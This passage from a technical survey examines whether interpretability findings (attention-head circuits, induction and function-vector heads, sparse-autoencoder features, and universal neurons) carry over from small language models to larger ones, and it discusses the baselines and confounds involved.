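| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needed fewer removals than Pythia on every task. The gap was wide for random sequences and factual recall but narrow for IOI, where Pythia 1.4B needed only two. When all the heads in the first layer were removed, the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 36% of its factual accuracy, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 97% and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 93%. The paper calls this a phase transition, but with only three sizes tested, the change could also be gradual somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence that the number of important heads changed is weak, because the text reports eight removals for the smallest model and the results table reports one.

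Attention type may not explain the whole difference. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and according to the paper, only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate the cause. Heads that share values are also hard to count fairly, because disabling one set of shared values affects six or seven heads at once.

The most serious doubt is whether the first layer specifically stores facts or does general work. In a control experiment using sequences such as the days of the week, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that removing five random first-layer heads from OLMo 1B lowered its accuracy by an average of 57.5 percentage points. Early heads process the input for everything that follows, so removing almost any of them is destructive. The Qwen2.5 study cannot rule out this explanation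 because its controls removed heads from other layers. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the first layer was also the bottleneck for IOI, as one would expect if it did general work.

Xu's main experiment held size roughly constant and varied the architecture and training data. It used Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. The changes in IOI accuracy, in percentage points, are below.

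| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model. Across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve combinations had the same most important group with a similar effect. Some heads were harmful even though their attention patterns suggested they would help. In one task, the models completed prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Removing the five heads in Pythia that attended most selectively to the correct city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%.

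Even so, the table makes the models seem to work more differently than they do. When Xu removed Pythia's name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model favoured the wrong name, so Pythia does rely on these heads for the answer, as Tigges and colleagues had found. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads did not change accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The experiment shows convincingly that the most damaging ablation varies between models of the same size, but it is less clear that the algorithm varies too.

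Baselines also need to be checked before comparing such studies. Xu found that GPT-2 small favours the right name on only 57% of prompts and concluded that it cannot do IOI. Wang's group had found 99.3% on very similar sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 80% accuracy. Pythia 1B had an average logit difference of 4.00 in Xu's tests, while the three Pythia models in *Architecture, Not Scale* had only 0.29 to 0.55. When the preference is that weak, a much smaller change in logit difference is enough to remove 80% of it.

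### How much depends on the method and the wording

Even within one model, researchers can get different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits from different versions of the same task shared on average between 30% and 66% of their most important connections. In one case, a circuit from one version of a task recovered only 39% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's behaviour on another version, while the circuit from that other version recovered 93%. A similar mismatch between a small model and a large one would therefore not show that model size was the cause.

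Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than others. Their six tasks included IOI, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of parts, and they defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

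The results depended on what counted as a part of a circuit. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, circuits were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to it. With EAP-IG, 89% of the parts a typical example used were in the task's circuit, but removing that circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, circuits were more specific but much less consistent. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 points more than removing another task's, but only 4% of the neurons a typical example used were in the task's circuit. Circuits built from SAE features behaved much like the neuron circuits in the one model where they were tested.

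Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks, which may do general work that any task requires. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks. So if IOI circuits in a small and a large model had similar components, these might only be the components that both models use for every task. Tigges and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing what the heads do, but a comparison based on overlap alone would not.

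Li and Subramani also repeated their analysis with relevance patching, a different way of estimating effects. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had 23% of their combined components in common, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had 56% in common. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, so differences between the circuits in two studies can't be attributed to the models if the studies used different methods.

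### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads provide a clear test of whether an expectation from small models holds in larger ones. Elhage and colleagues found them in toy transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues later proposed, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), that they account for most in-context learning in models of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. The researchers measured it by how much lower the model's error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

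"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the architecture so that a one-layer model could also form them. One-layer models had not shown the improvement before this change, but they did after it.

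Olsson and colleagues made clear that their evidence was weaker for larger models. In small models without MLPs, ablations gave strong causal evidence that induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the causal evidence was only medium, since the MLPs might also contribute. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and relied on correlations. They argued that because many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

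In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", an induction head has nothing to copy because "fast" does not appear earlier in the prompt. The model has to work out that the task is to give opposites.

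Another kind of head seems to do this. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose output encodes the task. To identify them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into a prompt whose examples have scrambled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. Some of these heads do not behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

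Few heads rank in the top 2% as both induction heads and function-vector heads, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still harmed it considerably, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds had mattered about equally.

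Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to the measure, not to model size. When they used the 2022 measure on models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. Head width may also confound the trend with size. Function-vector heads did not get steadily stronger in larger models. They were weakest in the smallest Pythia and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and they seemed stronger in models whose individual heads were wide for the model's size.

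The heads' development during training suggests how the earlier result could have misled people. In Pythia, induction heads formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads became prominent only at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more abstract one. Someone could have correctly predicted that large models would contain induction heads, formed at about the same point in training, and still have been wrong to expect few-shot learning to depend on them.

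### What models of this size can show

None of these comparisons of attention heads goes much beyond 7 billion parameters, and the largest Switch Transformer is more than 200 times that size. The best-known circuit study of a much larger model examined only the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, so it could not isolate the effect of size. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) compares models up to 70 billion parameters and reports that circuits are more similar within model families than across them, but its method leaves out attention heads, which implement most of the mechanisms described above.

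Within the range researchers have tested, small models are useful for deciding where to look in larger ones. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that uses a small model's circuit to predict which parts of a larger model matter. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more faithful than circuits estimated directly in the larger model. The predictions were worse for harder pairs of models.

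The choice of tasks limits the evidence as much as model size does. The smallest model compared has to be able to do the task, and on tasks that easy, extra size may bring no improvement. All but the weakest of Tigges's models ended training with about the same performance. These studies therefore provide little evidence about abilities that appear only in larger models, because there is no small-model circuit to start from. Tigges and colleagues thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

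A single counterexample within this range refutes a claim about all models, as happened with the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning. Consistent results within the range are weaker evidence about larger models. The relative importance of induction heads shifted between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, which a study that stopped at 70 million would have missed. A circuit that looks the same from 160 million to 7 billion parameters could likewise change its role between 7 billion and a trillion. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect familiar kinds of head in a trillion-parameter model, but finding out whether a behaviour depends on those heads would still require ablating them in that model, with random heads from the same layers ablated as a control.

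## How sparse-autoencoder findings change with model size

Most circuit comparisons stop at about 7 billion parameters, but researchers have applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to much larger models. About eight months after a detailed demonstration on a one-layer transformer, they had trained SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. SAEs are therefore one of the main sources of evidence about features in large models. But an SAE is also a trained network with its own size, so an apparent difference between the features of a small model and a large one may come from the SAEs.

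### The equations

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of feature activations z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, b and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row works as a detector for one candidate feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so ĥ is a fixed offset plus a few directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is.

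The penalty on activity in the training loss, λ Σ|zᵢ|, makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. Suppose h contains a single feature of strength a along a direction of length 1. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. Every active feature comes out too weak, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z, a design called TopK. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

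The size of the model under study and the size of the SAE's dictionary can vary independently. The number of active features per token and the amount of data the SAE trains on also matter.

### From one layer to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations and found features that were much easier to describe, such as one for Arabic script and one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

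The features that the autoencoder found depended on the size of its dictionary. A dictionary with 512 entries had one base64 feature, and one with 4,096 had three. One of these fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, which a small dictionary summarizes.

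A major concern at the time was that the method would not work on large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not published. They again found readable features, and some were far more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One feature responded to misspelt variable names, division by zero and other mistakes in code, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers forced it to be strongly active, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error.

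Feature splitting carried over too. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one, so a larger dictionary can add new features as well as split existing ones.

Training became harder as dictionaries grew. Dead entries, which no longer activate, made up about 2% of the 1-million-entry dictionary and 65% of the 34-million-entry one, leaving the larger with about 12 million live entries. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in a 16-million-entry SAE for GPT-4, partly by adding a training term that uses dead entries to model the remaining error.

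There is good evidence that SAEs can find readable features in large models, but weaker evidence that the typical feature is readable. Templeton et al. chose the features they described in most detail because those were easy to interpret. In a random sample, features were still clearly easier to interpret than neurons. Gao et al. looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones and reported that many of their features still mixed meanings, especially in GPT-4.

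### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Both groups found that SAEs improve predictably with size. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the training loss fell roughly as a power law in the amount of compute. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of a fully trained SAE with n entries, k of them active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

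L is the share of the variation in GPT-4's activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 entries and 0.30 for one of 16.8 million. Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the first term, but the second term stays at 0.20 regardless of dictionary size.

Gao's group also varied the size of the model under study, using a series of models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. This is one of the better-controlled tests of size in interpretability, because many circuit studies compare models that differ in both size and architecture. With 32 active features per token throughout, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

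One explanation is that larger models store more features. Another is that they have more features active at once, in which case a fixed limit of 32 active features would leave out more of what the model represents, even if the total number of features were the same. The choice of this limit, k, can matter a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. A setting that suits a small model could therefore give misleading features in a large one.

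### Rare concepts and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues found a rough rule for which concepts get their own feature. They gave the model a prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. The researchers did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

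A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live entries. For example, a mineral named once in every 5 million tokens would probably have no feature in the smallest dictionary, which had about 1 million live entries, but would probably have one in the largest, which had about 12 million.

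The rule implies that an SAE must be very large to find rare concepts. To find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, it would need about a billion live entries. If the model's residual stream had 8,192 dimensions, the SAE's encoder and decoder would together have 16 trillion weights, ten times as many as the largest Switch Transformer. Rarer concepts also require more training data. If learning this concept took a thousand occurrences, the SAE would need a trillion tokens. Templeton's group thought that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

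A missing feature is poor evidence of a missing concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model may also represent a concept through a combination of broader features, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If an interpretability agent reported that a model had no feature for a rare pathogen, a reviewer should ask how many live features the SAE had and how often the pathogen's name occurs in text.

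The evidence for the rule comes from one layer of one model and from concepts with unambiguous one-word names. The rule is harder to apply to a concept like deception, which a text can describe without using any particular word. The SAEs' training text also resembled Sonnet's own training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency affected what the model learned or what the SAE learned.

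### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE does not reproduce activations exactly. To measure how much the errors matter, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction, let the model continue, and see how much worse it predicts text. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L₀ is its loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but they calculated that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

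The two figures are compatible because setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the normal loss is 2.00 and the loss with zeros is 12.00, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 has recovered 98.2% of the difference. But language models improve slowly with compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute could also have a loss of 2.18.

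The baseline also makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Bricken's group recovered 79% of the loss with its main SAE, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary and a weaker penalty. Both scores are lower than GPT-4's, but this doesn't show that reconstruction improved with model size, because the baselines differed. In the one-layer model that Bricken's group studied, the baseline removed only the MLP's output and left the rest of the model working, which makes a high score harder to reach.

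Another common measure, the share of variance explained, can also be misleading. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally preserved the model's predictions better. SAEs on the residual stream preserved predictions well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and gradually better after that. A comparison of one layer in a small model with one layer in a large model could therefore reflect a difference in depth rather than size.

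The drop in effective compute when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's activations is a particular concern for strong models. Much of a strong model's advantage over a weaker one may lie in difficult predictions that are rare and so have little effect on average loss. An SAE could preserve the common predictions but lose these. The problem may grow when researchers trace circuits, because they need SAEs at several layers and the errors can build up. Reading neurons directly, which researchers reconsidered in 2026, requires no reconstruction.

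For experiments on a single feature, there is a simple way to keep the error from distorting the result. Instead of replacing h with an edited reconstruction, a researcher can add only the change to the original activation:

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list of feature activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that this separates the effect of the edit from the damage done by the reconstruction. It does not ensure that the new activation is one the model would ever produce on its own.

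### Whether two SAEs find the same features

If SAEs uncover the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched the same two features, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

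Two sparse-autoencoder dictionaries of 32,768 entries, trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M with different random seeds, shared only 42% of their features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,072 entries shared 30%. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had no similar feature.

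Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, but their results do not isolate the effect of model size. The SAE for Llama had four times as many entries as the one for Pythia, and they had already found that larger dictionaries overlap less within Pythia itself. The type of SAE also mattered, with those trained using the standard penalty agreeing more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared.

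More training data also increases agreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Model | SAE type | Shared at 5 million tokens | At 25 million | At 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
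| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |

Agreement rose with data in every row but showed no steady trend with model size, since it was highest in the mid-sized Gemma model. The three models come from different families, so these results do not rule out an effect of size.

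Ghosh and colleagues emphasise that SAEs could reconstruct activations well long before their features matched the reference. On Qwen3 8B, one BatchTopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. The lag between reconstruction and feature matching is real, but it partly reflects a baseline that makes high recovery scores easy to reach. The unrecovered loss was still nearly 50% larger after 5 million tokens than after 500 million.

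The agreement figures may also overstate how closely independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh's group shows, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely with different seeds, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Disagreement between dictionaries matters less if the features that fail to recur are unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in seed, and found that a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because Gerasimov's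 group used smaller dictionaries and required only similar decoder vectors for a match.

Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often represented phrases or broader topics. GPT-5 could predict with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable from its explanation alone.

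The individual unstable features changed from seed to seed, but the subspace they spanned changed much less. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary and found that it worked almost as well on another. They also compared the subspaces directly and found a large overlap, but this is less convincing than the classifier result because some overlap would occur by chance. The unstable features spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average direction.

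Checking whether a feature recurs across seeds helps in judging a claim about it. Gerasimov's group showed that researchers can pool features from several SAEs and build a new dictionary from the most stable ones with no apparent loss in reconstruction. Doing this would take far more compute for a model like GPT-4 than for GPT-2. The group's detailed measurements come from GPT-2, so it is still unknown whether stable features carry most of the signal in a very large model.

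Stability does not prove that features are meaningful either. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights scored about as well on interpretability, in several settings, as SAEs trained on trained models. Bricken's group had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of its one-layer model. Many of the features responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Such a control shows whether a high score reflects something the model learned, and it is as necessary for large models as for small ones.

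### Whether concepts are directions

Standard SAEs are based on the assumption that each concept is a direction and that an activation is a sum of such directions. Templeton and colleagues called this a useful theory but said it "still isn't that tested", and thought it quite plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes. Paulo and Belrose also cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly non-linear.

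A circle is the simplest example. The small transformers that add on a clock face represent numbers this way. Suppose that a language model placed the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with day j at

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

An SAE can combine its directions only in positive amounts, so it needs at least three to cover the circle that represents the days of the week. It could use seven, one for each day, with one active at a time. It could also use three directions 120 degrees apart, with up to two active at a time, and turning all three by the same angle would work almost as well. SAEs trained with different seeds could therefore learn different features from the same circle, which is one way that features can be unstable while their subspace is stable. A researcher who found seven separate day features might also overlook the circle, even though the model could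 use it to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related explanation on artificial data with known true features. When those features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. This shows that the mechanism can produce the observed pattern, but not that it explains most of the instability in GPT-2.

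Gao's group had not expected the second term in the GPT-4 scaling formula, the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes, but including it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than features represented as directions. Activations might also contain noise, which no dictionary could describe compactly, so the term is not clear evidence against the idea that features are directions.

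Representations that seemed nonlinear have sometimes turned out to be linear. Both Anthropic papers describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that meant "black piece here" or "white piece here" and concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Neel Nanda later found directions that meant "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece". Looking for the wrong concepts, as the first researchers did, may be a more common mistake with highly capable models if they use concepts that people wouldn't think to look for.

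Even if every concept is a direction, a single dictionary may not be able to represent all of them. Suppose a model places a thousand cities in a space of fifty attributes, such as population and distance from the sea. A circuit that recalls facts about Lisbon would read the Lisbon direction, while a circuit that reasons about ports would read the direction for distance from the sea. The activation for Lisbon equals both the Lisbon direction and a weighted sum of the attribute directions. Adding both together would give twice the real activation, so an SAE has to use one or split the activation between them. A small dictionary would mostly contain attributes, while a large one would have room for cities. A change in the features found could therefore come from the size of the dictionary, even if the model used both kinds of direction all along.

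### Comparing sizes within one family

The most direct test of the effect of model size would be to train the same kind of SAE on several sizes of one model family. Public SAE collections now make such comparisons easier. He and colleagues list Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models, as well as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. Their own collection covers Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, it includes SAEs for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it includes only the residual stream in the first nine layers, so researchers cannot use it to compare later layers across all three models.

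Comparisons between models that differ in more than size are difficult to interpret. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares ready-made SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B on 688 short texts. In both models, the features most specific to a category mostly tracked the form of a text, such as whether it stated a sum in symbols or in words, while the overall pattern of activity grouped texts by topic. This is weak evidence that SAE findings carry over to a model about seventy times larger. But a typical text activated about 1% of the dictionary in GPT-2 and between 7% and 38% in Gemma. This difference does not show that larger models have denser features, because the models also differ in architecture and training data, and their SAEs come from different sets.

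Even within one model family, any choice of dictionary affects the comparison between model sizes. Giving every model the same number of entries puts larger models at a disadvantage if they have more features. Scaling the dictionary with the width of the residual stream changes how finely the features split. Matching reconstruction error would be fairer, but the same error can mean a greater loss of ability in a stronger model. Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may make features in neighbouring layers look more alike than they would in independent runs. To separate the effect of model size from these choices, researchers would need to train SAEs with several seeds and dictionary sizes for each model.

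## Matching features and neurons between separately trained models

If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each of two models, feature 4,000 from one has no special relation to feature 4,000 from the other. The same is true of neurons in separately trained models. To tell whether a large model has the features of a small one, researchers first have to work out which features correspond, and the answer depends a good deal on the matching method.

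### Methods and their baselines

The simplest method is to run both models on the same text and look for units that are active on the same tokens. For unit i in one model and unit j in the other, with activations v, averages μ and standard deviations σ, the correlation over all tokens is

ρ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

A researcher computes this for every j, and the unit with the highest value is unit i's best match. Both models must split text into the same tokens, which rules out many pairs of models from different families.

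The search always returns a best match, even for a unit with no real counterpart. If two layers carry similar information, any two units from them will also tend to correlate somewhat. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore repeated the search after replacing the second model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They subtracted this baseline correlation from the original one and called the difference the excess correlation. A high excess correlation means that the neuron has a counterpart that matches it better than an arbitrary direction would.

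After pairing features, researchers can also compare how each model arranges them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features within each model, then checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards directions with little variance, then finds the combinations of the remaining coordinates that correlate most strongly between the models. Rotating a model's feature space changes neither score. Stretching it has little effect on the SVCCA score but can change the RSA score, so SVCCA can show high similarity where RSA shows low similarity.

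The baseline is the score after shuffling the pairs. It matters most for small sets, which score higher by chance. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), the average SVCCA score after shuffling was 0.05 for 228 features related to time and 0.15 for 24 features related to emotions.

The remaining method skips the pairing and fits a map from one model's residual stream to the other's:

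ĥ_B = P h_A + b

where h_A is an activation in model A, and training chooses the matrix P and offset b so that ĥ_B is close to model B's activation on the same text. As with SAE reconstructions, researchers then insert ĥ_B into model B and measure how well it predicts the next token. They can compare the result with each model's normal loss. A stricter baseline would be a map fitted after scrambling which activations belong together, since it could learn only model B's average activation.

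### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee's group compared five copies of GPT-2 small, trained on the same data from different random seeds, and did the same for GPT-2 medium. Across 100 million tokens, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one copy of GPT-2 medium had an excess correlation above 0.5. The researchers called these neurons universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

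Changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make to a model, so these figures give a rough upper limit for models that differ more. They do not show how the share changes with size. Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open but suggest that the share may fall in larger models. This would fit the two GPT-2 results, but Pythia 160M has a lower share than GPT-2 small, even though the two are close in size.

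The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. They are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one thing. Many respond to one word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous position, to negation, or to medical text.

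Some patterns in the neurons' weights also hold across model sizes. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the final token scores shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a group of related tokens, such as years, become more common after the middle layers. In the last layers, neurons that suppress such groups become the more common kind. Gurnee's group found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This comparison doesn't require matching individual neurons, so it can show that models share a type of neuron even if no particular neuron recurs.

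Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Most had therefore formed before the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. The share depends heavily on the threshold used, and at 300,000 steps it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

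Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the non-universal ones changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean GPT-2 works almost normally with about 94% of its neurons off, which is hard to believe. It is unclear from the description how they chose the control neurons, so the result is weak evidence that universal neurons are especially important.

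### Transformers and Mamba

SAE features match far better than neurons do. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia 160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token, instead of using attention heads. They trained SAEs with 24,576 entries on every layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and found each Pythia feature's best match anywhere in the Mamba model.

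| Compared with Pythia 160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia 160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model, with SAEs trained from another seed | 0.81 |

The last row is effectively a ceiling, because SAEs trained from different seeds don't fully match even when they are trained on the same model. Relative to that ceiling, changing the architecture reduced similarity only slightly more than changing the model's seed did. When the researchers compared the two models' neurons directly, they found almost no similarity.

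The figure for Mamba may be slightly too favourable, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many possible matches in Mamba as in the other copy of Pythia. Features also varied widely around the average. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features that scored below 0.2 had no clear meaning.

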